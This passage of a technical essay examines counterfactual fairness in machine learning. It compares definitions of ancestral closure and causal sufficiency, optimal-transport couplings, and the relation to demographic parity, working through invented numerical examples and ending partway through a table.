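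Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, move from closure to the assumption that A is a root node, which lets them sort the other variables into descendants and non-descendants of A. They give the example of a religion that depends on a person's geographical place of origin, and say that place of origin should then be protected too. From this they conclude that A will be a root node except in some "counterintuitive scenarios". The conclusion doesn't follow. In the graph

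REGION → RELIGION → score

the list is closed, but religion still has a parent. Only region is a root node. One could merge the two into a single attribute with four values, and that attribute would be a root node, but an analyst would then be asking what happens when both change and no longer about religion alone. For sex, which Zuo and colleagues point out can't be caused by education or salary, the problem doesn't arise.

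### Where the meanings come apart

The table applies the definitions to five invented cases. Coin tosses settle everything that a case doesn't mention, so there are no further causes to measure. The last column records whether the measured variables are causally sufficient.

| Case | No unprotected feature causes religion (Kusner and colleagues, De Lara and colleagues) | No observed cause or shared hidden cause (Fawkes and colleagues) | All ancestors measured and in the model (Plečko and Bareinboim) | Religion is a root node (Zuo and colleagues) | Causally sufficient |
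|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region affects religion and score; it is measured and protected | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Region affects religion and score; it is measured but not protected | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Region affects religion and score; nobody has measured it | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| A hidden teacher affects religion only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing causes religion; hidden talent affects score and grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

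No two of the four middle columns match, so a claim that a protected attribute is ancestrally closed is ambiguous unless the author says which definition applies.

The most important disagreement concerns the unmeasured region, which makes the gap between the groups an unreliable measure of the effect of religion. Closure fails here under the definitions of Fawkes and colleagues and of Plečko and Bareinboim, which already include the part of causal sufficiency that concerns A. Anyone using the other definitions must separately assume that there is no hidden cause. Zuo and colleagues do this by requiring jointly independent noise terms and assuming that there are no confounders. Their graphs have no bidirected arrows, so religion counts as a root node in that row.

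Fawkes and colleagues also assume independent noise, so they exclude hidden common causes of A twice. This is harmless in their paper, but it could mislead a reader who combined their definition of closure with a theorem from De Lara and colleagues, or the reverse. A model that meets the stronger definition also meets the weaker one, but a reader who inferred the stronger from the weaker would assume that a model excludes hidden common causes that it allows.

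None of the definitions of closure requires everything that causal sufficiency requires. If hidden talent affects both score and grades, for example, religion is closed under every definition, but the model omits a common cause. Causal sufficiency doesn't guarantee closure either. A model that includes region, religion and score can be causally sufficient even if region is unprotected.

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that closure is unrealistic. They cite redlining, where lenders reject applicants by postcode and so disproportionately reject minorities. Where people live is associated with their race, and a bidirected arrow can represent this association without specifying which caused the other. In the COMPAS data, they found that race was associated with both age and sex, and that no measured variable accounted for it. Such associations are a good reason to doubt that a dataset contains every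 common cause of race and the other variables, although they can also come from the way people were selected into the data. They don't undermine the advice about mother's race, which concerns only variables already in the analyst's graph.

### Whether counterfactual fairness requires closure

Fawkes and colleagues write that the 2017 paper mentions closure as an "explicit requirement" on the set of sensitive attributes. De Lara and colleagues cite them when calling closure a common hypothesis and a requirement for many frameworks, including counterfactual fairness. Plečko and Bareinboim also treat closure as part of that criterion.

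Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replies that closure "was never a fundamental property" of counterfactual fairness. He explains that the paragraph on closure grew out of a discussion with reviewers at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning, where he and his three co-authors first submitted the paper. They meant it as an example of how causal thinking might lead someone to revisit their choice of protected attributes. He accepts responsibility for introducing it in a confusing way. The paragraph appeared in a section called "Implications" under the heading "Ancestral closure of protected attributes", and he suspects that this led readers to think the definition implied closure. He says a better heading would have stated that counterfactual fairness allows the use of ancestors of A.

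The text of the definition supports his account of what the authors intended. It refers to a causal model, a set of protected attributes, the remaining features and a prediction, and places no condition on the parents of A. It also gives definite results when closure fails. If region is measured but unprotected, X − A is counterfactually fair and X − 2.2A is not, by the calculation in the previous section. The paragraph itself also says that a predictor may use a parent of A that is left off the list of protected attributes. There would be no point in saying this if closure were required, because no parent of A could then be left off.

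The misreading is still understandable, because Kusner and colleagues say that mother's race "should" be on the list, which a reader could easily take for a rule. Fawkes and colleagues also assume closure because it holds in most of the causal graphs they found in the fairness literature. Silva dismisses this as irrelevant, because papers that introduce new concepts keep their examples simple. How often closure holds in published graphs doesn't affect what the definition requires, but Fawkes and colleagues are mainly criticising the models that researchers fit. If researchers assume closure and independent noise in nearly all of those models, the criticism applies to them whatever the definition says.

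Without a closure requirement, counterfactual fairness allows spurious variation, as with X − A, unless the analyst has measured the source of that variation and protected it. Plečko and Bareinboim's objection that counterfactual fairness rules out spurious variation by construction therefore needs more revision.

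## What the two assumptions imply together

In this section, ancestral closure means that no feature in X is a direct cause of A, as De Lara and colleagues define it. If ancestral closure and causal sufficiency both hold, the features that one group would have had under the other value of A have the same distribution as the other group's actual features. In the law school model, if all the black students had been white, their scores and grades would have had the same distribution as the white students' actual scores and grades. Researchers can therefore estimate this distribution from the white students' data, even though they can't observe what the black students would have scored.

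### The derivation

Closure keeps every feature out of the equation for A. What remains is A = f(U_A), so A depends only on its own noise.

The next step is to write the features as a single function of A and their noise terms. This is possible because the graph is acyclic. Suppose that earlier grades affect the entrance score, with these invented equations:

X2 = 3.0 + 0.2·A + U2

X1 = 15 + 5·A + 5·X2 + U1

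Substituting the equation for X2 into the equation for X1 gives

X1 = 30 + 6·A + 5·U2 + U1

and now only A and noise appear on the right. De Lara and colleagues prove that this always works in an acyclic model. One starts with the features that have no parents except possibly A and substitutes forwards through the graph. Writing U_X for all the features' noise terms together, the result is

X = F(A, U_X)

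An intervention that sets A to a replaces only the equation for A, so the features become F(a, U_X), with F and the noise U_X unchanged.

Causal sufficiency makes U_A independent of U_X. Since A is computed from U_A alone and F(a, U_X) from U_X alone, A and F(a, U_X) are independent as well. With the symbol ⊥ for "is independent of", and X with the subscript A←a for the features after the intervention,

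X_{A←a} ⊥ A for every value a

This property is ignorability, which some statisticians call exchangeability. It gives the claim about black and white students in two steps:

P(X_{A←1} = x | A = 0) = P(X_{A←1} = x | A = 1) = P(X = x | A = 1)

The left-hand equality is ignorability. The right-hand one holds because setting race to 1 changes nothing for a student whose race is already 1.

Without closure, a feature could influence A. Then A would depend partly on U_X, and the independence would generally fail. It would also fail if a hidden factor affected both U_A and U_X, as region did in the earlier example of religion and test scores.

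### Why a randomised trial has this property

Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients. The treated patients may then do worse than the untreated ones even if the drug helps. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, this problem disappears. Closure holds because no characteristic of the patients affects the toss. The toss also shares no cause with the patients' health, so the noise terms for the two are independent. If the untreated patients had taken the drug, their results would have had the same distribution as those of the treated patients. Researchers can therefore estimate the drug's average effect by subtracting the untreated group's average result from the treated group's.

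Fawkes and colleagues draw this comparison to criticise causal models of fairness. A researcher who runs a trial knows that ignorability holds because she assigned the treatment at random, whereas an analyst who fits a model with closure and independent noise to data on students claims the same property without having assigned anything. Fawkes and colleagues accept the comparison as an approximation for sex at birth in a whole population, but not for people selected into a dataset. They find it far-fetched for race. In the United States, a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood, each of which is likely to affect almost anything researchers measure later in the child's life.

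### Relative exogeneity is enough

The derivation used only one part of causal sufficiency, the independence of U_A from U_X. The noise terms within U_X could depend on one another in any way. De Lara and colleagues therefore assume only relative exogeneity, which combines closure with U_A ⊥ U_X.

The difference matters in the law school data because relative exogeneity doesn't imply that scores and grades are unrelated among students of the same race, which would be implausible. Kusner and colleagues base their Fair Add predictor on an additive model in which the error terms for scores and grades are independent of race and sex but may be correlated with each other. Academic ability could then raise both a student's score and her grades. A model that leaves ability out is not causally sufficient, but ignorability still holds if ability has the same distribution in every group.

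A has to be independent of the features' noise terms taken together. In the earlier example with two coins, A was independent of each feature's noise separately, but A could be computed exactly from the two features together.

Relative exogeneity is also slightly stronger than ignorability. Suppose a feature takes the value 0 or 1 with equal probability in each group. Anyone in group 0 would have had the same value in group 1, but anyone in group 1 would have had the opposite value in group 0. Setting A to either value then gives a fifty-fifty split in both groups, so ignorability holds. But the pairing of people with their counterparts depends on which group we start from. A person in group 0 with the value 1 has a counterpart in group 1 with the value 1, while a person in group 1 with the value 1 has a counterpart in group 0 with the value 0. De Lara and colleagues prove that under relative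 exogeneity, the pairing from group 1 to group 0 is the reverse of the pairing from group 0 to group 1.

### The four combinations

Closure and sufficiency can each hold or fail without the other. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Causally sufficient | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Race affects scores and grades, and all the noise terms are independent. Ignorability holds. | Race affects scores and grades. Hidden ability also affects both but is unrelated to race. Ignorability holds, because relative exogeneity does. |
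| **Not closed** | Birthplace, which is measured but not protected, affects both religion and income. Ignorability holds only among people with the same birthplace. | Sex, which is measured but not protected, affects marital status and income. Hidden illness also affects both. Ignorability fails, even among people of the same sex. |

The protected attribute is race in the top row, religion in the bottom left cell and marital status in the bottom right. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) uses marital status as its example of a protected attribute with a cause in the model. Marital status depends on gender, since there are more widows than widowers.

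The conclusion in the top right cell depends on which variables the hidden cause affects. If it also affected race, the model would still be ancestrally closed, but ignorability would fail.

The bottom left cell resembles a standard graph in the fairness literature. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, for instance, gives birthplace as a measured common cause of race and a recidivism score, with mutually independent noise terms. To see what survives without closure, write B for birthplace and X for income:

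A = f(B, U_A)

X = g(A, B, U_X)

Both religion and income depend on B, so X_{A←a} is generally not independent of A. But among people with the same birthplace b, religion depends only on U_A, and g(a, b, U_X) depends only on U_X. Since these noise terms are independent,

X_{A←a} ⊥ A given B

Suppose that half the population was born in the capital, that being born there adds $10,000 to a person's income, and that belonging to religion 1 adds $2,000.

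| | Religion 0 | Religion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, born in the capital | $40,000 | $42,000 |
| Average income, born elsewhere | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Share born in the capital | 25% | 75% |
| Average income overall | $32,500 | $39,500 |

The groups differ by $7,000, although religion contributes only $2,000. To find what members of religion 0 would have earned in religion 1, the analyst takes the incomes of religion 1 within each birthplace and weights them by the birthplaces of religion 0:

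0.25 × $42,000 + 0.75 × $32,000 = $34,500

This is $2,000 more than they earn now, as it should be. The calculation needs some members of religion 1 from each birthplace, because otherwise there would be no incomes to use.

The analyst could instead protect both birthplace and religion. The list of protected attributes is then closed, and ignorability holds jointly for interventions that set both. For example, someone from outside the capital who belongs to religion 0 would earn $12,000 more on average if they had been born in the capital and belonged to religion 1.

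### Counterfactual fairness then implies demographic parity

De Lara and colleagues prove in Proposition 16 that, under relative exogeneity, every counterfactually fair predictor computed from the features and A satisfies demographic parity.

Such a predictor has the form Ŷ = h(X, A). After an intervention that sets A to 1, the prediction is h(F(1, U_X), 1), which depends only on U_X and is therefore independent of A. Ignorability thus holds for predictions as well as for features. The rest of the proof is a chain of equal probabilities, for any prediction y:

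| Probability | Why it equals the one above |
|---|---|
| P(Ŷ = y given A = 1) | |
| P(Ŷ_{A←1} = y given A = 1) | Setting A to its actual value changes nothing |
| P(Ŷ_{A←1} = y given A = 0) | Ignorability |
| P(Ŷ_{A←0} = y given A = 0) | Counterfactual fairness |
| P(Ŷ = y given A = 0) | Setting A to its actual value changes nothing |

Counterfactual fairness gives its equality for every combination of features x, so it also holds on average over the people with A = 0.

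The restriction to predictors computed from the features and A is necessary. A predictor that outputs the noise term of A is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1, but in the law school model it gives every white student a 1 and every black student a 0.

De Lara and colleagues prove the result by pairing people with their counterparts. A fair predictor gives both members of each pair the same prediction. Under relative exogeneity, the counterparts of the black students have the same distribution of features as the actual white students. So a fair predictor gives black and white students the same distribution of predictions.

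Fawkes and colleagues reach the same conclusion in Proposition 6, using the chain of probabilities. They assume closure and full mutual independence of the noise terms, which is more than the proof needs. If an analyst's model meets these assumptions and fits the data, any predictor that is fair under the model satisfies demographic parity on those data, even if the model's counterfactuals are wrong. They conclude that in many applications parity may be all that the analyst has achieved.

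The guarantee depends on how well the model fits. When researchers regress entrance scores on race, the residuals average zero in each racial group, but they may vary more in one group than in another. A predictor built from those residuals would then give the groups the same average prediction but different distributions of predictions.

The implication can also show that a decision process is unfair. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.2% of its 8,442 male graduate applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. Peter Bickel and his colleagues found that admission rates within departments hardly differed by sex, and that women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. They concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. William Kruskal objected that a hidden factor might affect both the choice of department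 and admission, which would make comparisons between men and women within a department misleading.

Kruskal's hidden factor would break causal sufficiency but not relative exogeneity, because it doesn't affect sex. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* confirms that counterfactual fairness then still implies demographic parity. Leaving aside how people came to apply, the gap of nearly ten percentage points therefore shows that admissions were not counterfactually fair with respect to sex, with or without such a factor. This doesn't contradict Bickel's conclusion about the committees, because counterfactual fairness also counts the effect of sex on which department a person applies to, and the committees didn't control that.

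Parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness in general, but Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give conditions under which the two are equivalent. They assume that A shares no common cause with the features or the outcome, and they use faithfulness to exclude predictors in which effects of A cancel out exactly. They also assume that, once A is known, only the features that A does not affect carry information about the outcome. Under these assumptions, the two standards are equivalent if and only if no open path connects A to the features it does not affect.

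One of their examples is a dataset in which race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether anyone commits it. They simulated a similar error in census data on income, using an artificial protected attribute. With their counterfactually fair predictor, the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by only 0.0005. When they simulated selection into the data instead, the rates differed by 0.13 or 0.14.

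If closure fails because of a measured common cause, the proof still works within each level of that cause. In the example of religion and income, subtracting $2,000 from the incomes of people in religion 1 gives a counterfactually fair predictor. It satisfies parity among people born in the capital and among people born elsewhere, but its overall averages for the two religions are $32,500 and $37,500.

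*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also arrives at a conditional form of parity, by defining the counterfactual differently. Its procedure infers one variable V from a person's record, keeps V fixed, and redraws the remaining noise instead of carrying it over. If V is a student's knowledge, the redrawn noise might include whether a neighbour disturbed her homework. Under this definition, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity among people with the same V. Parity in the whole population follows if V is independent of A.

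### Replacing the causal model with a matching

Under relative exogeneity, an analyst can use the data to find the distribution of features that black students would have had if they had been white, without needing a causal model. But the analyst can't tell from the data which white student's record corresponds to which black student.

A coupling is a rule that pairs each person in one group with one or more counterparts in another, each with a probability. De Lara and colleagues define a transport-based counterfactual model as a set of couplings between the groups' observed distributions. The coupling from group 1 to group 0 must be the reverse of the one from group 0 to group 1, and people whose attribute doesn't change must keep their own features. Under relative exogeneity, the true causal coupling meets these conditions, but so do infinitely many others, including one that assigns every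 black student a white student at random.

De Lara and colleagues choose among them using optimal transport, which Black and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020. Optimal transport matches two distributions in the way that minimizes some measure of distance, here the average squared distance between a person's features and those of her counterpart. Suppose three black students have entrance scores of 30, 33 and 36, and three white students have scores of 36, 39 and 42. Matching them in order changes each score by 6 points, an average squared distance of 36. Matching them in reverse order changes the scores by 12, 6 and 0 points, an average squared distance of 60. With a single feature, the optimal matching always preserves rank, so a student at the 80th percentile of one group gets a counterpart at the 80th percentile of the other.

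With several features, there is no single ranking to preserve, but the groups can still be matched so that the total difference between counterparts is as small as possible. De Lara and colleagues applied this method to the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. A man of 190 cm and 80 kg had a female counterpart of 177 cm and 59 kg. Matching height and weight percentiles separately worked less well because it produced combinations atypical of women.

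### When the matching equals the causal counterfactual

Theorem 12 of De Lara and colleagues gives conditions under which optimal transport finds the same counterparts as the causal model:

- The model is acyclic and satisfies relative exogeneity.
- A person's features and her value of A determine her noise terms U_X exactly, so she has one counterpart. Call the rule that gives it T(x).
- The features have a probability density in each group, which excludes features with only a few possible values, and their variances are finite.
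- T is the gradient of a convex function.

With one feature, the condition on T means that T never reverses the order of two people. With several features, it means that T is the gradient, or vector of slopes, of a bowl-shaped (convex) function. By a known theorem, exactly one such gradient maps one distribution of this kind to another, and it is the optimal transport map. Relative exogeneity ensures that T maps one group's distribution to the other's, so if T also meets the condition, it must be the optimal transport map.

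In the linear law school model, the match is exact. The causal counterpart of a black student with features (x1, x2) is

T(x1, x2) = (x1 + w1, x2 + w2)

This map is the gradient of the convex function ½(x1² + x2²) + w1·x1 + w2·x2. No matching has a smaller average squared distance, which can also be checked directly. In any matching, the average change in features must equal the difference between the group averages, (w1, w2). The average squared distance is never less than the squared length of the average change, so it is at least w1² + w2². Only moving everyone by exactly (w1, w2) achieves this minimum. With the invented coefficients from the first section, the minimum is 6² + 0.2² = 36.04, and optimal transport gives the student with a score of 33 and an average of 3.4 the same counterpart as before, with a score of 39 and an average of 3.6.

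The argument also covers linear models in which features affect one another, because the causal counterfactual is still a constant shift. An analyst who knew that the model was linear and met the conditions could estimate the shift from the group averages without knowing the graph.

Transport and causal counterparts match less closely in real data. Using 800 students from each group, De Lara and colleagues found that the two were broadly similar, although transport matched some unusual students badly. They also trained predictors of first-year grades with a penalty for treating transport counterparts differently. As they increased the penalty, unfairness fell by almost exactly the same amount whether they measured it with transport pairs or with pairs from the linear causal model. This supports the theorem in practice, but the comparison assumes the linear model is correct.

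### An example where the matching fails

De Lara and colleagues also give an example, their Example 6, in which relative exogeneity holds but optimal transport gets the counterparts wrong:

X1 = U1

X2 = A·X1² + U2

A = U_A

Here U_A is independent of U1 and U2. Changing A from 0 to 1 leaves X1 alone and adds X1² to X2, so the causal map is

T(x1, x2) = (x1, x2 + x1²)

For a smooth map to be a gradient, the effect of x2 on the first output must equal the effect of x1 on the second. Here they are 0 and 2·x1, so T is not a gradient and can't be the optimal transport map.

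Two people in group 0 show what goes wrong. The cost is the squared distance between a person and the counterpart.

| Person's features | Causal counterpart | Cost | Counterparts swapped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 9) | 81 | (2, 6) | 37 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 6) | 16 | (3, 9) | 50 |
| Total | | 97 | | 87 |

Swapping the counterparts lowers the objective that optimal transport minimizes, so optimal transport can't keep both causal pairs. It changes X1 for some people, even though A has no effect on X1. A predictor that outputs X1 is counterfactually fair in the causal model, but an audit based on optimal transport would report it as unfair.

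*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) proposes transporting one feature at a time, in the order of the causal graph. In this example, X1 has the same distribution in both groups, so the method leaves it unchanged. Among people with the same X1, the two groups' distributions of X2 differ by X1², so transporting X2 conditional on X1 recovers the causal map. To use this method, the analyst must know the order in which the features affect one another.

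### Choosing the matching

Any predictor that treats all matched pairs equally satisfies demographic parity, whichever coupling the analyst uses, because the proof relies only on the groups' observed distributions. De Lara and colleagues prove a converse for classifiers: if a classifier satisfies parity, some coupling makes it look counterfactually fair. Pairing people who received the same decision produces such a coupling. They regard this as an ethical risk because a company could use it to defend a classifier that discriminates against many individuals, so they argue that practitioners must be able to justify the coupling they choose.

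Optimal transport can also give wrong counterfactuals when relative exogeneity fails. De Lara and colleagues write that the condition holds almost always in fairness problems, but A's lack of observable causes supports only closure and doesn't rule out a hidden cause that A shares with the features. In the example of religion and income, optimal transport would match members of religion 0 to the incomes observed in religion 1, which average $39,500, but the correct counterfactual average is $34,500. If birthplace is in the data, the analyst can avoid the error by matching people only with others born in the same place.

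## What the assumptions leave open about a single person

Closure and causal sufficiency together determine how black students' scores would have been distributed if they had all been white, but not the coupling that matches individual students with their counterparts. Counterfactual fairness compares a person's prediction with her counterpart's, so whether a predictor is fair can depend on the coupling.

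### A correlation that no experiment can measure

An example from Silva makes the gap easy to calculate. Each person has two potential scores, X_{A←0} and X_{A←1}, but we observe only the one for the group she belongs to. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. The model is

A = U_A

X = U_0 if A = 0, and X = U_1 if A = 1

Here the noise term of X is a pair of numbers, (U_0, U_1), which the definition of a structural causal model allows. The pair is independent of U_A, and X doesn't cause A, so both assumptions hold for every value of ρ.

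If a person in group 0 has a score of x, her score in group 1 is normally distributed with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The table gives the results for someone one standard deviation above average (x = 1).

| ρ | Expected score in group 1 | Standard deviation of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

If ρ = 1, she would have had the same score in the other group. If ρ = 0, her actual score does not help predict the other one, so the best guess is the average. If ρ = −1, she would have scored one standard deviation below average.

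The two groups have identical distributions of scores, so the predictor Ŷ = X satisfies demographic parity whatever ρ is. It is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. If ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1, a person with any score in one group could have had any score in the other, so a predictor that uses only X and A is counterfactually fair only if it gives everyone the same prediction. If ρ = −1, a predictor that outputs X in group 0 and −X in group 1 is counterfactually fair, because it gives each person the same output she would get in the other group.

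A researcher who could assign people to groups at random would learn the distribution of X_{A←0} from one group and that of X_{A←1} from the other. Neither distribution depends on ρ. To estimate ρ directly, she would need both scores from the same people, and each person supplies only one. A doctor can sometimes observe both outcomes in one patient by giving one drug and then another, assuming the patient hasn't changed in between, but a person can't grow up in one group and then grow up again in the other. De Lara points out that the problem would remain even if someone found a way to randomise race, so it is separate from the familiar objection that nobody can run experiments on race.

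Other measurements can narrow the range of ρ. Suppose a measured variable that A doesn't affect accounts for 90% of the variance in scores and contributes equally to both of a person's potential scores. Then ρ is at least 0.8, because the remaining parts of the two scores can at worst be perfectly negatively correlated, which gives 0.9 − 0.1. But, as noted earlier, fairness analysts rarely have such a variable.

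The invented law school student's score had she been white can depend heavily on ρ. She is black and scored 33, where the average is 30 for black students and 36 for white students. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. With ρ = 1, she would have scored 39 if white, as the linear model implied. With ρ = 0, her expected score would have been 36. With ρ = −1, it would have been 33, so race made no difference to her score, although it lowers black students' scores by 6 points on average. In that last case, the first section's "prediction from noise" is no longer fair, because it subtracts the group average from her score and so gives 3 for her actual record and −3 for her record as a white student.

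### Two salary models with the same data

Plečko and Bareinboim give a pair of models, in their Examples 14 and 16, that agree on the graph and the observed distribution but disagree about fairness. Let A be sex, with 0 for women and 1 for men, let X be performance at work, and let Y be salary, both on arbitrary scales. The first model is

A = U_A

X = −A + U_X

Y = A + X + U_Y

where A is a fair coin, U_X and U_Y are standard normal, and all the noise terms are independent. Women perform better by 1 unit on average, and men receive a bonus of 1 unit for being men. The two effects cancel, so everyone would have had the same salary as a member of the other sex.

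The second model changes only the equation for performance:

X = −A + U_X for women, and X = −A − U_X for men

A standard normal variable has the same distribution when its sign is reversed, so men's performance is still normal with mean −1 and variance 1. The salary equation hasn't changed either. The two models therefore generate exactly the same data. But a person's salary as a man now differs from her salary as a woman by −2·U_X. Take a woman with U_X = 1 and U_Y = 0.5:

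| | Actual | As a man, first model | As a man, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance X | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Salary Y | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Under the second model, women who perform better than the average woman would have earned less as men, and women who perform worse would have earned more. The gains and losses average out to zero. In terms of Silva's example, the correlation between a person's two potential performances is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

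Both models are Markovian, and sex has no causes in either. De Lara proves that two Markovian models with the same graph and the same observed distribution also give the same result for every intervention, so no experiment on sex or performance could distinguish these two.

Silva objects that the first model doesn't really concern counterfactual fairness, because it contains an existing salary but no prediction. He writes that a fair predictor of salary would be built from U_X, which equals X + A in the first model. This is a reasonable complaint about what Plečko and Bareinboim use the example to criticise, but adding a predictor doesn't remove the ambiguity. For the woman in the table, X + A is 1 in the actual world. If she were a man, it would still be 1 under the first model but −1 under the second.

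Plečko and Bareinboim's Proposition 4 states that if the model is Markovian and at least one variable lies on a causal path from A to Y, observational data do not determine the effect of A on an individual's outcome, even when the complete causal graph is known. Nor do they determine the effect of A on the distribution of outcomes among people who share the same features and the same value of A. Counterfactual fairness requires this second effect to be zero.

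An analyst can still judge some predictors without knowing the coupling. A predictor that uses only measured variables that A doesn't affect is fair under every coupling. If closure and causal sufficiency hold, a predictor computed from the features and A that violates demographic parity is unfair under every coupling. For most other predictors, whether they are fair depends on the coupling.

Kusner and colleagues deal with this by requiring the analyst to supply the full model, including its equations. Plečko and Bareinboim object that the analyst would need access to decision-makers' minds and companies' internal systems. Their own example suggests that such access wouldn't resolve the difficulty. Its two models have the same salary equation, which describes the decision, but they differ in how each employee would have performed as a member of the other sex, which the company's files don't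 record.

### Whether parity is enough

Rosenblatt and Witter (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two standards are "basically equivalent". The previous section proved one direction, that counterfactual fairness implies parity, using an independence assumption. Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the latent variables, the unmeasured influences that a fair predictor uses, are independent of the protected attributes. They defend this partly on moral grounds, since they take latent variables to represent what is within a person's control and think it would be wrong for a person's inherent worthiness to depend on race. This moral argument gives a reason to hope that the latent variables are independent of the protected attributes, but it isn't evidence that they are.

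The dispute is about the other direction. Their Theorem 4 states that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. The proof labels the original predictor's output as the latent variable U and defines a new predictor as Ŷ = U. Parity makes U independent of A. Since the new predictor depends only on U, changing A while holding U fixed leaves the prediction unchanged.

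The new predictor gives everyone the same output as the old one, so the modification only renames things. Silva calls this mistake reification, because it treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. The first section described a predictor that outputs U1 for black students and −U1 for white students. It satisfies parity, but a black student who receives a 3 would have received −3 if white. Calling her 3 a latent variable doesn't keep it fixed when her race changes, because it is computed from her race and her scores.

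Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate the objection. They cite a 2022 result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a predictor satisfying parity may fail counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. They say their own theorem covers the case where only the predictor is given and they can build "a causal model of our choice". On this reading, Theorem 4 means only that some model makes the predictor fair. Silva notes that an adversary could also choose a model that fits the data and makes the predictor unfair. If A may affect every feature, matching people with counterparts at random produces such a model, unless the predictor gives everyone the same output. Parity and counterfactual fairness are therefore not equivalent in any useful sense, because whether a predictor counted as counterfactually fair would depend on who chose the model.

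Proposition 19 of De Lara and colleagues is a more careful version of the same idea. For any classifier that satisfies parity, some coupling makes it look counterfactually fair, which an unscrupulous company could exploit.

Suppose a lender approves 40% of the applicants in each group, and income is the only feature. It approves the 40% with the highest incomes in group 1 but the 40% with the lowest incomes in group 0. If people would keep their income rank in the other group, 80% of applicants would have received a different decision there. But if an analyst assumes that ranks reverse, so that the highest earner in one group corresponds to the lowest earner in the other, every applicant gets the same decision as her counterpart. The analyst can report that the lending rule is perfectly fair, and no data on income will contradict the report.

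### Assumptions that choose a coupling

Few people would accept the lender's coupling, but rejecting it requires a further assumption. The most common one is additive noise, as in the linear law school model. If X = h(A) + U and the same U applies in every group, changing A shifts X by the same amount for everyone in a group.

Silva compares the equation X = A + ε with X = A + ε_A, where a person has a different error for each value of A. If these errors have the same distribution for every A, no experiment can distinguish the two equations. An analyst looking for a linear predictor that satisfies parity will arrive at X − A in both cases. With a single error, X − A equals ε and is counterfactually fair. With separate errors, it equals ε_0 for someone in group 0 but would have equaled ε_1 had they been in group 1, so it generally isn't counterfactually fair. Parity leads to counterfactual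 fairness in the first case only because the equation makes the strong assumption that a person's error would be the same whatever their value of A.

Data can refute the assumption of additive, independent noise if the groups' distributions differ in shape, as in the earlier example of religion and region. But a model can pass this test and still get the counterfactuals wrong. In Silva's example, the groups have identical distributions, so an additive model fits perfectly even when ρ is 0 or −1.

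Rank preservation is a weaker assumption than additive noise because it doesn't require the distributions to have the same shape. Optimal transport also produces it when there is only one feature, and it still selects a single coupling if that feature is continuous. If entrance scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 among black students and 4 among white students, no additive model with independent noise would fit. Under rank preservation, the student who scored 33 would have scored 40 if white, one standard deviation above the white average of 36.

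De Lara considers rank preservation a legitimate choice and says that most articles on individual counterfactuals use it, but he stresses that neither observations nor interventions can establish it. It could fail, for example, at a school that lets only boys play football, if training takes time away from study. An athletic girl might have had lower marks as a boy, while a girl with no interest in sport would have had the same marks. If the athletic girl's actual marks are slightly higher, she could have ranked below the other girl had both been boys.

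Rank preservation can also enter an analysis unannounced. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmarks for producing fair predictions standardises an ordinary prediction within each group and converts it back to the scale of the whole population:

fair prediction = μ + σ · (original prediction − μ_a) / σ_a

where μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of the original predictions in group a, and μ and σ are those for everyone. Suppose two groups of equal size have average predictions of 2.8 and 3.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. The overall mean is 3.0 and the overall standard deviation is 0.25. Someone in the first group with an original prediction of 2.95 receives 3.25, and so does someone in the second group with 3.35. If the original predictions are normally distributed, the rule is counterfactually fair when people would keep their rank on the original prediction.

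Rosenblatt and Witter value this method because it preserves order within each group. They report that it and a similar benchmark beat three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva disputes the comparison. Rosenblatt and Witter attribute one of the three algorithms to Kusner and colleagues. That algorithm deletes the protected attributes, but Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness partly as an alternative to this.

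For outcomes with only two values, ranks give little information, and researchers can assume monotonicity instead. Suppose a school admits 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, and both causal assumptions hold. The share of people whom the school would admit whichever group they were in could be anything from 0% to 30%. Monotonicity here means that nobody would lose a place by moving from group 0 to group 1. That share is then 30%, another 20% would be admitted only as members of group 1, and the other 50% would be rejected in either group. Plečko and Bareinboim mention monotonicity as an assumption strong enough to identify such quantities. The assumption would fail if the school ran a scheme that admitted some members of group 0 whom it would otherwise have rejected.

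### Stating the choice openly

Since evidence can't determine the coupling, De Lara proposes that analysts state it separately from the rest of the model. In an ordinary structural causal model, the same equations describe the observed data, the effects of interventions and the coupling, so changing an equation to get different counterfactuals can easily worsen the model's fit to the data.

He illustrates the problem with an imaginary randomised trial. The average health outcome is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, with a standard deviation of 1 at each dose. Alice took a dose of 4 and had an outcome of 5. De Lara describes three models that agree about the results of every such trial, and they imply the following for Alice:

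| Correlation between outcomes at the two doses | Alice's expected outcome at a dose of 6 |
|---|---|
| 1 (ranks preserved) | 6.9 |
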